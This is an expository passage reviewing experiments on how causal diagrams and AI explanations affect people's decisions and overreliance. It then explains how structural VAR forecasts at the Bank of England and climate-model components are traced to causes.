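The short diagrams raised accuracy by 13 to 21 percentage points. Highlighting the same arrows in orange on the full diagram also helped, although for weight the improvement over no diagram could have been due to chance. In the last experiment, a fourth group saw the short diagram with two extra variables and arrows. Their accuracy was 63.3 per cent, which was not reliably better than with no diagram.

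The full diagrams made no reliable difference in any of these experiments. This is a better result than in 2020, when diagrams lowered accuracy, even though these topics were familiar and these diagrams were larger. The harm therefore seems to depend on the question. Nearly nine in ten people already knew the answer to the question about Jane's weight, so a diagram could mislead many more people than it could help.

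The experiments also somewhat overstate the benefit of the short diagrams. Kleinberg and Marsh decided on the best answer first and then showed people only the arrows that led to it. In the highlighting experiments, the instructions said that orange marked the most important information for the question. The results therefore partly measure how well people follow hints. A forecaster who writes for many readers can't give such hints without knowing what each reader has to decide.

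A short causal pathway can steer people's choices. One question described Daniel, who wants to lose weight and spends his weekends watching television and cooking. Participants chose whether he should add more vegetables to his recipes or fast-forward through the commercials, since food advertisements influence what people eat. Without a diagram, 96 per cent chose the vegetables and 1 per cent chose skipping the commercials. With a short diagram of the chain from advertisements to diet to weight, the figures were 55 and 44 per cent.

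Kleinberg and Marsh point out that acting on the direct cause is more likely to work when the links in a chain are uncertain, though they didn't mark either answer as wrong. If each link works 80 per cent of the time, changing Daniel's diet has an 80 per cent chance of affecting his weight, while skipping the advertisements has a 64 per cent chance. Similarly, a short account of how oil raises freight costs and freight raises shop prices might make readers want to act on oil, even if acting on freight would be easier and more effective.

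### Overload, belief and confidence

The amount of information in the harmful diagrams seems to explain only part of the harm. In the questions about invented systems, 92 per cent of people were right with the simplest diagram and 81 per cent with a more complex one. But adding two arrows to Kleinberg and Marsh's short diagrams removed much of their benefit, even though the diagrams were still small. The researchers conclude that people mainly have trouble working out which parts of a diagram matter for the decision.

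They also argue that the highlighting experiments count against the main alternative explanation, that people have trouble fitting a diagram to their existing beliefs. The highlighted and plain diagrams contained the same information, so both should have been equally hard to fit. But someone who reads only the orange arrows has fewer claims to reconcile with their beliefs, which weakens this argument.

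If causal information lowers accuracy because it conflicts with people's beliefs, it should hurt people with more experience of a subject more. The evidence for this is thin. On the question about preventing diabetes, all the people with type 2 diabetes who got no causal information answered correctly, compared with only 41.7 per cent of those who got it, but the two groups together had just 19 people. On retirement savings, the information lowered accuracy whether or not people had made choices in a retirement plan. Among people who said they knew less about finance than others their age, accuracy fell from 80.6 per cent without information to 51.6 per cent with the diagram. Among those who said they knew more, it fell only from 66.7 to 62.2 per cent. The difference between these groups could be due to chance, but it isn't what the theory predicts.

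In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) asked 337 participants to answer four questions about health and money and explain their answers. For each question, the researchers randomly added a text, a diagram or nothing. Accuracy was 61.6 per cent with nothing added, 53.5 per cent with text and 50.1 per cent with a diagram, which supports the earlier finding of harm.

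People who saw a text or diagram mentioned their knowledge and experience less often, but still brought in many considerations of their own. One thought a healthy diet was the hardest change because it takes effort every day, while another thought it was one of the easier options. When the best answer was medication for high blood pressure, one person chose exercise because they felt doctors prescribe too many drugs. The researchers had to count this as an error, although it may reflect a difference in values more than a misunderstanding of the causes.

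When people had no causal information, those who cited prior knowledge, experience or how easy an option would be were more often right. When they were given diagrams, none of these reasons predicted accuracy. The paper's abstract links such reasoning to worse decisions, but the reported results for diagrams don't show that.

Participants also described how well the information fitted their beliefs. Among people given text, those who reported a partial match were less accurate, and those who reported no match were more accurate. Among people given diagrams, only those who said they had relied entirely on the diagram did better. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that two accounts are hardest to reconcile when they partly agree, and that people whose beliefs don't match the information at all ignore it. This is plausible, but the study was exploratory and didn't measure whether people's beliefs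 were correct, which matters because ignoring a diagram is a good strategy only for someone who already knows the answer.

Zheng and colleagues found a clear effect on confidence. In the repeat of the weight experiment, the share of people who were very confident fell from 82.6 per cent without information to 69.5 per cent with the diagram. In the diabetes experiment, it rose from 41.7 to 68.8 per cent. But lost confidence can't fully explain the errors, because among people who were very confident about weight, 91.5 per cent were right without the diagram and 81.8 per cent with it. Participants also rated their confidence after answering, so finding the question harder may have lowered both their confidence and their accuracy.

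Confidence is also an unreliable sign of who needs help. In Kleinberg and Marsh's final experiment, 800 people chose how much information they wanted on each of the twelve topics. They chose the basic diagram most often and the full one only 14 per cent of the time. On average, people were most confident and least accurate when they chose no diagram. Their accuracy was 64.6 per cent in those cases, compared with 80.2 per cent when they chose the basic diagram. Because people chose for themselves, some of this gap may reflect differences between the people who made each choice.

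### From the program to the world

All these diagrams described causes in the world. An explanation of a program's prediction can be true without describing such causes, and readers may not notice the difference. Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested this in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* with a story about Tom, who wants a higher salary. An AI system has predicted that he earns less than £30,000.

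The 93 participants considered nine factors that might be related to pay. These included a degree, which plausibly raises a salary, an office plant, which doesn't, and expensive clothes, which are more likely to be a result of high pay. One group saw only the factors, a second also saw the system's prediction of Tom's salary, and a third saw the prediction and an explanation for each factor. The explanation for the plant was that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned one. Participants rated each factor from 0 to 100 on whether they would expect people with it to earn more, and on whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of earning more.

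The explanations made people more willing than either of the other groups to recommend action, such as Tom buying an office plant. The effect was small, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in ratings, but it appeared for most factors. The exceptions were education and choice of sector, for which recommendations were already strong. The explanations didn't significantly change how well people thought the factors predicted pay, compared with seeing the prediction alone, so their greater willingness to recommend action didn't merely reflect a belief in a stronger correlation.

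The explanation correctly described how changing an input would change the program's output, but people treated it as advice about what to change in the world. Tešić and Hahn then tried to correct this mistake with 271 new participants. Half read a note saying that correlation doesn't imply causation. For those who saw explanations, the note added that the explanations described correlations the AI system had found, not causes of higher pay.

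The note worked, in that people who saw it with the explanations were no more willing to recommend action than people who saw only the prediction. But in this second experiment, the prediction alone made people more willing to recommend action than people who saw no prediction, so the note may not have removed all of the AI system's influence. Participants also saw the note just before they answered, so it was much more prominent than the usual disclaimer in a program's instructions.

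A general warning also doesn't help the reader distinguish between the factors. When the note was present, recommendations seemed to fall for almost all nine, but the drop was justified for only some of them. A user who wants advice needs to know that a degree can raise a salary and a plant can't, which requires a causal account of pay. The explanations were also unusually misleading, because the researchers invented them and presented any one of nine changes as enough to reverse the prediction, which would be true of few real models.

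### Understanding, and the feeling of it

People can like an explanation without learning anything from it. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, measured liking and learning separately. They showed 127 people the output of a simulated app that predicted whether a drinker was over the legal limit to drive. The app used a standard formula with five inputs: the amount drunk, the drinker's weight and sex, the time spent drinking, and whether the drinker's stomach was full.

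Participants guessed the app's verdict on 40 people and saw the right answer after each guess. The control group saw only the verdict, for example that John was over the limit. The causal group was also told that he was over because he had drunk four units. The counterfactual group was told the verdict and also that he would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. Everyone then guessed the verdicts on 40 new people without feedback. The satisfaction and trust scores in the table are average totals from questionnaires.

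| Group | Correct guesses | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was reliably more accurate than the control group, but only by about two cases in every 40. The causal group's accuracy didn't differ reliably from that of either group. The paper gives an effect size of 0.22 standard deviations for the difference between the counterfactual and control groups, but the averages and spreads it reports imply about 0.57. Even the best group wasn't far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing "over" or "under" at random.

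The explanations ranked differently on satisfaction and trust than on accuracy. People liked the counterfactual explanations more than the causal ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate. The causal explanations also scored lower than no explanation, though this difference could be due to chance. A company that asked users only how satisfied they were might have dropped the causal explanations as worse than none, even though they may have helped slightly.

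The counterfactual message contained more information than the causal one, so this result isn't evidence against explaining forecasts by their causes. Both messages named the same cause, but the counterfactual one also showed which side of the limit a nearby amount fell on. The causal message, that John was over the limit because he drank four units, left out what would have happened otherwise, which an account of a mechanism should include.

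People in all three groups got better at judging cases by sex or by whether the drinker's stomach was full, but not by weight, units of alcohol or drinking time. Warren and colleagues think people find categories easier to learn than quantities. If so, forecasts of prices or growth will be harder to learn from, because their inputs are mostly quantities.

People don't always prefer counterfactual explanations. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 54 people watched short driving scenarios and explained why a car had acted as it did. Another 382 people rated the explanations. They judged explanations that gave a purpose, such as that a car slowed down to let someone pass, significantly better than counterfactual ones. The more an explanation seemed to refer to a purpose, the more highly they rated its quality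 and trustworthiness.

The people who wrote these explanations had only watched the cars, so they couldn't have known what computation would produce such behaviour. The raters judged how good an explanation sounded, and the experiment didn't require it to be faithful. Designers who tuned a system to such ratings would run the risk Lipton warned about.

People also overestimate their own understanding. Zheng and colleagues describe research on the *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people think they understand how something like a zipper works, then rate their knowledge lower after having to explain it. A user who says a forecast now makes sense may never have had to explain it. Asking that user to predict the next forecast, or what would change this one, tests understanding better than asking whether the forecast makes sense.

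### When explanations make people accept errors

The most serious practical danger is *overreliance*, which means accepting wrong recommendations. Users can agree with a model more often without becoming more accurate. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user agrees with 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so she also gets 80 right. With explanations, she agrees with 75 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. Her agreement rises from 80 to 90, but she still gets 80 right and accepts more of the model's errors.

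Something like this may have happened in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). People made decisions about cases from a census dataset and a student dataset with the help of an AI prediction. They saw the prediction alone or with an explanation written by a language model in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The style made no detectable difference to accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, but the effect of explanations was small, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in reliance. The extremely persuasive explanations seemed to have less of this effect, possibly because people found them unconvincing.

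If neutral explanations raised agreement without raising accuracy, some of the extra agreement must have been with wrong predictions. But the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) also didn't establish a difference in accuracy between forms of assistance. Its participants relied on the AI more, and found the task less demanding, when the AI showed high confidence. A confidence figure may influence people as much as an explanation does, despite being much shorter.

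Explanations can also make people feel they understand a system while they follow its bad advice. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a simulated app that recommended insulin doses. Participants who saw rules contrasting the recommended dose with an alternative reported understanding the app better than those who saw no explanation, but they were no better at predicting its recommendations and tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

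Other experiments have found that explanations reduce overreliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) contrasts work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations seemed to help people use AI support more efficiently, with work by Bansal and colleagues, in which they could increase overreliance. The effort it takes to check an answer may explain such differences. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews research that assumes people weigh the effort of using an explanation against its benefits, and finds that explanations reduce overreliance when they are easy to digest. If checking an explanation takes as long as solving the problem, most people will probably skip it and trust the answer.

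The same review describes an experiment in which explanations increased trust in correct and incorrect suggestions alike. Clickable sources made people more likely to accept correct suggestions and less likely to accept incorrect ones. Users can open a source and compare it with the suggestion, but they often have no similar way to check a fluent argument. Language models sometimes invent sources, though, so users have to open them.

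The harbour master could use the barometer explanation this way. If the program forecasts a calm day because the dial reads 1030, he can look at the black clouds outside and suspect that the dial has jammed. If a language model instead wrote a plausible story to justify whatever number the program produced, he would have no particular reason to inspect the dial. To help users catch errors, an explanation should be faithful and name something they can check.

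Designers can also explain why a model is uncertain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites evidence that this may help by drawing attention to inconsistencies in the model's output. Interfaces can also make people think for themselves before they accept an answer. This has reduced overreliance in experiments, but it has often made the system less pleasant to use. User satisfaction is a poor measure here too, because a tool that catches more errors may annoy its users.

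Some of the variation comes from the users. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites evidence that attitudes to AI predict error detection better than demographic traits do, and that people with favourable attitudes are more likely to rely on AI too much. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people worked on three tasks with a chatbot that the researchers had seeded with plausible false information. A typical overreliant user skimmed the response and copied all of it, while a more careful user read it thoroughly and took only the relevant parts. An explanation is unlikely to help users who skim, because they probably won't read it.

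### Wrong causes and divided forecasts

In the experiments on diagrams, the causes shown were correct, or at least consistent with published guidance. Participants could therefore do well by trusting them completely, so the experiments can't show whether anyone would have spotted a false arrow. Charles and Kendall (2025), in *Causal Narratives*, ran a series of experiments with causal accounts that could be wrong. These accounts influenced people's decisions in ways that a rational use of the data would not justify. Responses varied widely, partly because participants also built their own causal models from the data. If two graphs fit the same records and an economist gives readers the wrong one, the economist should therefore expect some of them to act on it.

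Most participants in this research were also members of the public making a few hypothetical choices. A professional who uses the same forecasting model every week sees which of its forecasts fail, and may learn which explanations to distrust. People with more education may also respond differently to short explanations. In Kleinberg and Marsh's final experiment, people with some graduate education were right 65 per cent of the time when they chose the basic diagram, compared with 79 per cent of people whose education had ended with a bachelor's degree. Kleinberg and Marsh suggest that the more educated group may have distrusted a diagram that seemed to leave things out.

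Few experiments have used forecasts. Warren and colleagues cite one on sales forecasting, in which contrasting explanations made people feel they understood the system better, but they were worse at finding a change to the inputs that would alter an outcome than at predicting the outcome from the inputs. The survey for Causal Articulation Theory didn't give anyone an explanation to use.

None of these experiments showed participants a forecast divided into amounts for separate pathways. A direct test could use the economist's price forecast of 1.38. One group would see only the total. A second would also see that oil accounts for 0.98 and the dock strike for 0.40. A third would see that 0.50 of oil's share is direct, while the other 0.48 and all of the strike's 0.40 come through freight. The researchers could then ask participants what the forecast would be if the strike ended, or if the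 government held freight at its normal cost. The answer to the first question is 0.98. The answer to the second is 0.50, because controlling the cost of freight would remove the strike's effect as well as part of oil's.

The second group has enough information to answer the question about the strike but not the one about freight. If the third group did no better than the second on freight, the extra detail would not have helped them. If they did worse on the strike, it would have made their answers worse, as the two extra arrows did in Kleinberg and Marsh's short diagrams.

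## Practice: tracing economic and climate forecasts to causes

Central banks have explained their forecasts to the public for many years. Every quarter, the Bank of England publishes a three-year forecast of inflation, growth and unemployment, with an account of the forces behind it. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed this work at the Bank's request. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), he writes that a central bank uses its forecast both to choose a policy and to explain that choice to the public.

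The causes matter for both purposes. Higher interest rates deal with the cause of rising prices when people are spending too much, but not when a war has cut off gas supplies.

### How a vector autoregression makes a forecast

A *vector autoregression*, or VAR, forecasts several variables from their own recent values. Here is an invented one for growth and inflation, both measured in percentage points above normal:

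- growth = 0.5 × last quarter's growth − 0.1 × last quarter's inflation + u₁
- inflation = 0.2 × last quarter's growth + 0.6 × last quarter's inflation + u₂

The coefficients come from fitting the equations to past records. The terms u₁ and u₂ are what the equations don't predict, and the forecaster usually sets them to zero for future periods. Bernanke counts VARs among "black box" statistical models because they use little or no economic theory.

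Suppose growth is now 1 and inflation is 2. The forecast for next quarter is growth of 0.3 and inflation of 1.4. Putting those numbers back into the equations gives growth of 0.01 and inflation of 0.90 for the quarter after that.

In the next quarter, growth turns out to be 2.3, which is 2 above the forecast, and inflation is 1.4, exactly as forecast. With the new data, the forecaster raises the growth forecast for the following quarter by 1.0, to 1.01, and the inflation forecast by 0.4, to 1.30. These revisions equal the growth error multiplied by growth's coefficients, 0.5 × 2 for growth and 0.2 × 2 for inflation.

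This is already a faithful account of the revision. Growth was 2 points higher than expected, and in these equations high growth raises the forecasts of both variables. But the account doesn't explain why growth was high, which is what a policymaker wants to know.

### From errors to shocks

To name causes, economists assume that the errors come from *structural shocks*, which are unforecast disturbances with a named cause. A burst of consumer spending is a demand shock, and a technology that makes production cheaper is a supply shock. The assumption is written u = B × shocks, where B is a table of numbers that gives the immediate effect of each shock on each variable. By convention, the shocks are uncorrelated with one another and each has a variance of 1. For growth and inflation, B might give these equations:

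- u₁ (growth) = 1 × demand + 0.5 × supply
- u₂ (inflation) = 1 × demand − 0.5 × supply

With errors of 2 and 0, the only solution is a demand shock of 1 and a supply shock of 2. The demand shock raised inflation by 1 point and the supply shock lowered it by 1 point, so inflation matched the forecast only because the two effects cancelled. They don't cancel in the following quarter, when the demand shock adds 0.8 to the invented VAR's inflation forecast and the supply shock subtracts 0.4, giving the revision of 0.4.

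The numbers in B come from a simulated economy that Brignone and Piffer (2026) use to introduce their method in *Structural forecast analysis*. Both are economists at the Bank of England, but their paper is research in progress and not the Bank's official view. In their simulation, supply shocks have their largest effect two periods after they hit. Inflation was again exactly on forecast, but the new forecast showed it falling temporarily below its long-run average of 2 per cent because most of the supply shock's effect was still to come. Someone who looked only at the inflation error would have seen no reason for the change.

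### Five sources of error and revision

In that example, the forecaster knows the true equations. Real forecasters have to estimate them again as new data arrive, and statistical offices also revise the old data. Brignone and Piffer therefore divide forecast errors and revisions into five components:

- the effects of new shocks in the latest quarter
- changes in the estimated effects of past shocks
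- changes in the future shocks that the forecaster assumes, for example to keep interest rates on a chosen path
- changes in the estimated long-run average
- changes in any other fixed part of the model, including the influence of data from before the period under study

If the equations are known, the data never change and the forecaster assumes no future shocks, only the first component is left.

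The second component is easy to misread. Suppose the model's spring estimate is that last year's demand shock is adding 0.5 points to inflation, and new data in summer reduce that estimate to 0.3. A chart of the revision will show −0.2 for demand, even though demand is still raising inflation, by less than the forecaster thought. Brignone and Piffer warn that a revised demand shock can even push the growth forecast up and the inflation forecast down, although a demand shock itself moves both in the same direction.

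### British inflation in 2022

Brignone and Piffer applied the method to a VAR of the British economy with four variables: the Bank of England's interest rate, GDP, consumer prices and oil prices. For each quarter from the end of 2021 to the middle of 2025, they made a forecast using only the data available at the time. They then traced the errors to demand, supply, energy and monetary policy shocks.

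In the second quarter of 2022, soon after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, inflation was about 2.25 percentage points above the model's forecast, a very large miss for a single quarter's inflation. Only about 1 point came from that quarter's supply and energy shocks. Demand and monetary policy shocks accounted for much of the rest. GDP growth was within about 0.05 points of the forecast because large shocks in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, as they did in the simulation, where the inflation error was zero.

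A quarter later, inflation was below the forecast, and the model's forecast for the following quarters fell. Mildly favourable energy and supply shocks explained part of the fall, but another large part came from new estimates that revised down the inflationary effect of earlier shocks. At the end of 2022, the inflation forecast went up again, mainly because of demand shocks but partly because the estimated long-run average had risen.

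The table gives the average share of the forecast errors from each source over the whole exercise.

| Source | Inflation error | GDP growth error |
|---|---|---|
| Latest shocks | 71% | 60% |
| Reassessed past shocks | 21% | 31% |
| Long-run average and other fixed parts | 8% | 9% |

A central bank that published this breakdown every quarter would often have to correct its earlier explanations, and it would deserve credit for saying so. Attributing everything to the latest news would be simpler, but it would be wrong about the model for nearly a third of the average inflation error.

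### The same forecast with different shocks

The breakdown into named shocks depends on B, and the forecast doesn't. Suppose the errors in a two-variable VAR are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. This quarter, the first variable's error is 1 and the second's is 0. The simplest choice of B makes each error equal to one shock:

- u₁ = shock 1
- u₂ = shock 2

Shock 1 then accounts for the whole error. But the following equations fit the data equally well:

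- u₁ = 0.71 × shock 1 − 0.71 × shock 2
- u₂ = 0.71 × shock 1 + 0.71 × shock 2

The solution is now 0.71 for shock 1 and −0.71 for shock 2. Each shock contributes 0.5 to the error in the first variable. In the second variable, they contribute 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel. The first choice of B implies that nothing happened to the second variable, while the second choice implies that two shocks hit it at once.

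The second B is a 45-degree rotation of the first, and any other angle would also work. In every case the shocks are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, and the errors have the same variances and correlation. The forecasts are also identical, because the forecasting equations don't contain B. Forecast accuracy therefore can't be used to choose between the versions, just as more records could not show whether oil drives freight or the reverse.

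Economists choose between rotations by adding assumptions. One approach, the *Cholesky decomposition*, puts the variables in order and assumes that a shock to a later variable can't affect an earlier one within the same quarter. In the example above, it selects the first B. Another, from Blanchard and Quah, assumes that demand shocks have no permanent effect on the level of output. Neither guarantees sensible results. When Bergholt, Canova and colleagues (2025) applied Blanchard and Quah's assumption to American data in *What Drives the Recent Surge in Inflation?*, the "supply" shock moved growth and inflation in the same direction, as economists expect a demand shock to do.

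*Sign restrictions* rule this out by requiring a demand shock to move growth and inflation in the same direction and a supply shock to move them in opposite directions. Brignone and Piffer use such restrictions for Britain, and tell their other two shocks apart in the same way. For example, a supply shock that raises growth also raises oil prices, while an energy shock that raises growth lowers them.

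These assumptions are easier to believe, but they leave many possible versions of B. In the simulated economy, the two alternatives in the table below satisfy the sign restrictions and fit the errors exactly as well as the true B. In the first, a demand shock raises growth by 1.1 and inflation by 0.82, while a supply shock raises growth by 0.2 and lowers inflation by 0.76. In the second, a demand shock raises growth by 0.82 and inflation by 1.1, while a supply shock raises growth by 0.76 and lowers inflation by 0.2. The table divides the same errors, 2 for growth and 0 for inflation, between demand and supply shocks.

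| Choice of B | Growth: demand | Growth: supply | Inflation: demand | Inflation: supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| First alternative | 1.67 | 0.33 | 1.25 | −1.25 |
| Second alternative | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.44 | −0.44 |

More extreme rotations can attribute almost all of the growth error to demand, or almost all of it to supply. Brignone and Piffer avoided this difficulty in the simulation by using the true rotation, since they weren't testing ways of finding it. The simulation therefore shows what an economist can learn once B is known.

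A common way to handle the remaining uncertainty is to draw rotations at random, keep those with the right signs and report an average. If every permitted rotation in the simulated economy gets equal weight, the average contributions to the growth error are 1.00 from demand and 1.00 from supply. This matches the truth only because the true B is in the middle of the permitted range. If the first alternative were true, the data would look the same and the averages would still be 1.00 each, although the correct values would be 1.67 and 0.33.

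Researchers still disagree about how much such weights influence published results. Brignone and Piffer call sign restrictions an active field of research, citing work by Baumeister and Hamilton and by Inoue and Kilian, among others. Economists can also narrow the range with outside knowledge, for example by requiring the estimated shocks to agree with well-documented events.

### An uncertain baseline

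Even with B settled, the shares can change a lot. Bergholt and colleagues estimated a VAR of American growth and inflation for 1983 to 2022 and compared three sets of estimates, all consistent with the data. Each type of shock, demand or supply, had almost the same effects on the economy in all three sets. Yet the first set attributed more than two-thirds of post-pandemic inflation to supply, the second attributed more than two-thirds to demand, and the third divided it about equally.

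The differences came from the baseline, the path inflation would have followed without shocks. In a simple model where inflation each quarter is a constant plus 0.9 times its previous value, raising the constant by 0.05 raises the next forecast by only 0.05 points but the long-run average by 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5 points. Two such models are hard to tell apart by checking their forecasts against the data, even though shocks have to account for half a point more inflation in one than in the other. A shop price forecast has the same problem if nobody is sure what a normal oil price is.

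Bergholt and colleagues prefer to solve this problem by adding an artificial observation to the data, which pulls the baseline towards a plausible average. The three sets of estimates then give similar explanations, with demand accounting for more than half of the movement in American inflation in 2021 and almost 80 per cent in 2022. Subtracting the average from the data beforehand, or taking the median over all the estimates, leads to a similar conclusion. Brignone and Piffer also add an artificial observation, so this instability probably affects their British results less.

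Agreement between these remedies gives some confidence in the baseline, but it doesn't settle what caused the inflation. Beckworth and Horan (2025), in *How Much Did Macroeconomic Policy Matter?*, also conclude that demand explains most of the American surge. By contrast, Dao, Mishra and Leigh (2024), in *Inflation’s Rise and Fall*, study 21 economies and attribute the swings in inflation largely to energy and supply shocks, not to overheating. They also break inflation down differently, separating underlying inflation from the gap between it and the headline figure. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect differences in the countries studied and in how a shock is defined, but a central bank could cite respectable research for either account.

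### Is the narrative a rationalisation?

Brignone and Piffer's narrative comes after the forecast, but it is a rationalisation only if it doesn't describe how the program made the forecast.

Part of the narrative passes this test. If the inflation forecast rose because growth was higher than expected, or because new data raised the estimated long-run average, anyone can confirm this by rerunning the equations with the old value. The names of the shocks do not pass. Saying that the program cut its inflation forecast because it had detected a supply shock is a rationalisation of what the program did, since it would have made the same cut under any rotation, including one in which the supply shock was close to zero.

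The same words could still be a true account of the economy. Firms may have become more productive, and this may be why inflation is about to fall. Economists should read the method this way, as a theory of what caused the errors that the program only recorded. Such a theory needs evidence from outside the forecast.

For some forecasts, B is part of the computation. An economist might ask how inflation would respond to a 20 per cent rise in oil prices caused by a war, compared with the same rise caused by a global boom. The program needs B to work out which other variables would move with oil prices in each case. If the economist attributes the resulting forecast to an energy shock, the explanation is faithful because a different B would have led to a different forecast, though it can still be wrong about the world.

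### What judgement adds

Central banks' published forecasts are harder to explain than a VAR's output because people adjust them. According to Bernanke, no central bank relies entirely on models. At the Bank of England, the staff prepare a forecast, the nine members of the Monetary Policy Committee discuss it, and both groups make changes. For example, committee members came to believe that inflation was feeding into wages more strongly and for longer than the models implied, so they changed the inflation and wage forecasts.

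Suppose the models forecast inflation of 3.0 per cent and the committee adds 0.5 points for this reason. A faithful account of the published 3.5 per cent forecast lists the 0.5 points separately as judgement and gives the committee's reason. If the Bank instead divided all 3.5 points between demand and supply shocks, the account would be a rationalisation, even if the committee was right about wages.

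In practice, the adjustments are hard to separate. The Bank starts each forecast from the previous one and usually adds new judgements to the old, so a forecast can include adjustments made several rounds earlier for reasons that no longer apply. The staff's records of these adjustments help, but Bernanke warns that judgements can "paper over problems with the models" and delay the discovery that the economy has changed.

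The Bank also publishes Key Judgements, the committee's preferred interpretations of the outlook. Bernanke says that these are related to the numerical adjustments but not identical to them, so readers can't assume that the published reasons and the changes in the numbers match one to one. The forecast may not even have a single set of reasons, because it is supposed to be the committee's "best collective judgement", a phrase that nobody has defined, and a member who disagrees has no formal way to dissent from the forecast itself.

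Bernanke recommends a test that would make explanations of past errors more faithful. The Bank's forecasts depend on assumptions about future energy prices, interest rates, exchange rates and government spending. The staff can rerun an old forecast with the values that actually occurred. Suppose the Bank forecast inflation of 3 per cent, the outcome was 8, and the rerun with actual energy prices gives 6. In the model, wrong assumptions about energy prices account for 3 of the 5 points of error. The staff could then remove the committee's adjustments. If the result drops from 6 to 5.5, the adjustments had made the error half a point smaller.

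This method changes the inputs to the forecast, so it doesn't rely on anyone's memory of why they made a judgement. The Bank already does something similar about once a year, when it separates errors caused by its assumptions from those with other causes, such as misreading the link between unemployment and wages. The remaining error could still come from the model, the judgements or new shocks, and the staff would need further reruns to tell them apart.

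### Does causal structure improve accuracy?

For an ordinary VAR forecast, naming the shocks can't improve accuracy, because the named and unnamed versions give the same forecast. It can help only when economic theory constrains the forecasting equations themselves. The Bank's main model, COMPASS, is built this way, with equations for how households and firms make decisions and how slowly they change wages and prices.

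The Bank's experience with COMPASS is not encouraging. Bernanke found that the model tended to predict too quick a return to normal, including to 2 per cent inflation, and lacked detailed energy and financial sectors. The staff no longer use it to predict the effects of interest rates, and they rely increasingly on models of particular sectors and on purely statistical ones. They now use COMPASS mainly as a framework for combining those models' results with human judgement. But the Bank had also failed to invest in the models meant to fill COMPASS's gaps, so its experience doesn't show that a better-maintained structural model would have done worse than a statistical one.

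*Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) reports that the Bank's inflation forecasts remained accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite large recent errors. Bernanke found that the Bank's accuracy had fallen sharply in recent years, but by about as much as that of other central banks and British forecasters. These forecasts all mix models with judgement, so comparing them also doesn't show whether causal structure improves accuracy.

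### Climate models and their parts

Climate scientists have an advantage over economists because they know many of the laws that govern their subject. A *dynamical climate model* uses equations from physics to calculate how air, water and heat move. It uses simplified formulas, called *parameterisations*, for clouds and other processes too small to calculate directly. Most parts of the model represent processes in the world, and scientists can change a part and see how the result changes.

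O’Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, use this practice as a guide for machine learning. They distinguish three kinds of understanding:

- **Instrumental:** knowing how well a model performs.
- **Statistical:** knowing how its inputs relate to its outputs, which is what tools such as LIME and SHAP can provide.
- **Component-level:** knowing which part of the model is responsible for a success or an error.

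One of their examples is Gleckler and co-authors' 1995 study of early climate models. The models implied that the ocean in the southern hemisphere carried heat partly in the wrong direction, towards the equator. The researchers suspected the models' treatment of clouds, because models at the time differed widely in how clouds affected the heat that Earth absorbs and loses. They replaced the models' figures for this effect with observations and recalculated the ocean's heat transport, which then went towards the pole.

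Replacing the cloud figures changed the result, and the researchers could compare that change with physical knowledge and observations. A rotation of B could never be tested this way, because it leaves every forecast unchanged. The explanation was about the model, but it also helped the researchers find a mistake in how the model represented the world.

Machine-learning models can have meaningful parts too, if their designers build them in. O'Loughlin and colleagues describe a weather model that became unstable in forecasts of more than about ten days. Its developers traced the problem to a mathematical operation that treats the map as flat and repeating, which fails at the poles. They replaced it with a version designed for a sphere, and the model stayed stable for up to a year. A score for each input would have helped little, because the fault was in how the model processed all of them.

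Another of their examples compares accuracy, a comparison that is missing for central banks. Beucler and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce the effects of rising air and clouds in a simulated climate. One network had no physical constraints, a second was penalised during training for breaking laws such as the conservation of energy, and a third had layers that enforced those laws. The unconstrained network was the most accurate in a climate like the one in the training data, but both constrained networks did better in a climate 4 degrees warmer.

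This supports the idea that causal or physical structure is most useful when conditions change. But the network trained with a penalty also did well, so the benefit is not due to the built-in layers alone. The advantage of the layers is that scientists know why the network conserves energy and can expect it to do so in a climate they haven't tried. The comparison also used well-established laws. An economist who built into a network the assumption that people always expect 2 per cent inflation would gain nothing from it once those expectations changed.

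COMPASS contains this assumption about long-run expectations, which helps to explain why the model's inflation forecasts return to target. So economists can also have component-level understanding of their models. But they often lack an independent way to check a component, such as the satellite and ground measurements that climate scientists have for clouds. When COMPASS performed poorly, the Bank worked around it with other models and judgement, which made the final forecast harder to trace to any one part.

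The parts of a climate model interact, so the behaviour of the whole isn't the sum of what each part does alone. O'Loughlin and colleagues accept that separate components may never fully explain some important results, such as how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. A model can also match the records for the wrong reasons. Errors in two parts may cancel, much as the demand and supply shocks did in the simulated economy, and the model will then match only until something changes and they no longer cancel.

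Scientists can look for such errors by running a model under very different conditions. Standard simulations had not exposed that CESM2, an American climate model, was too sensitive to warming. The fault became clear when Zhu and colleagues simulated the last ice age and the model became unstable. The model behaved normally again with an earlier version of its formulas for cloud particles, which led scientists to find and correct wrong particle concentrations in the new version.

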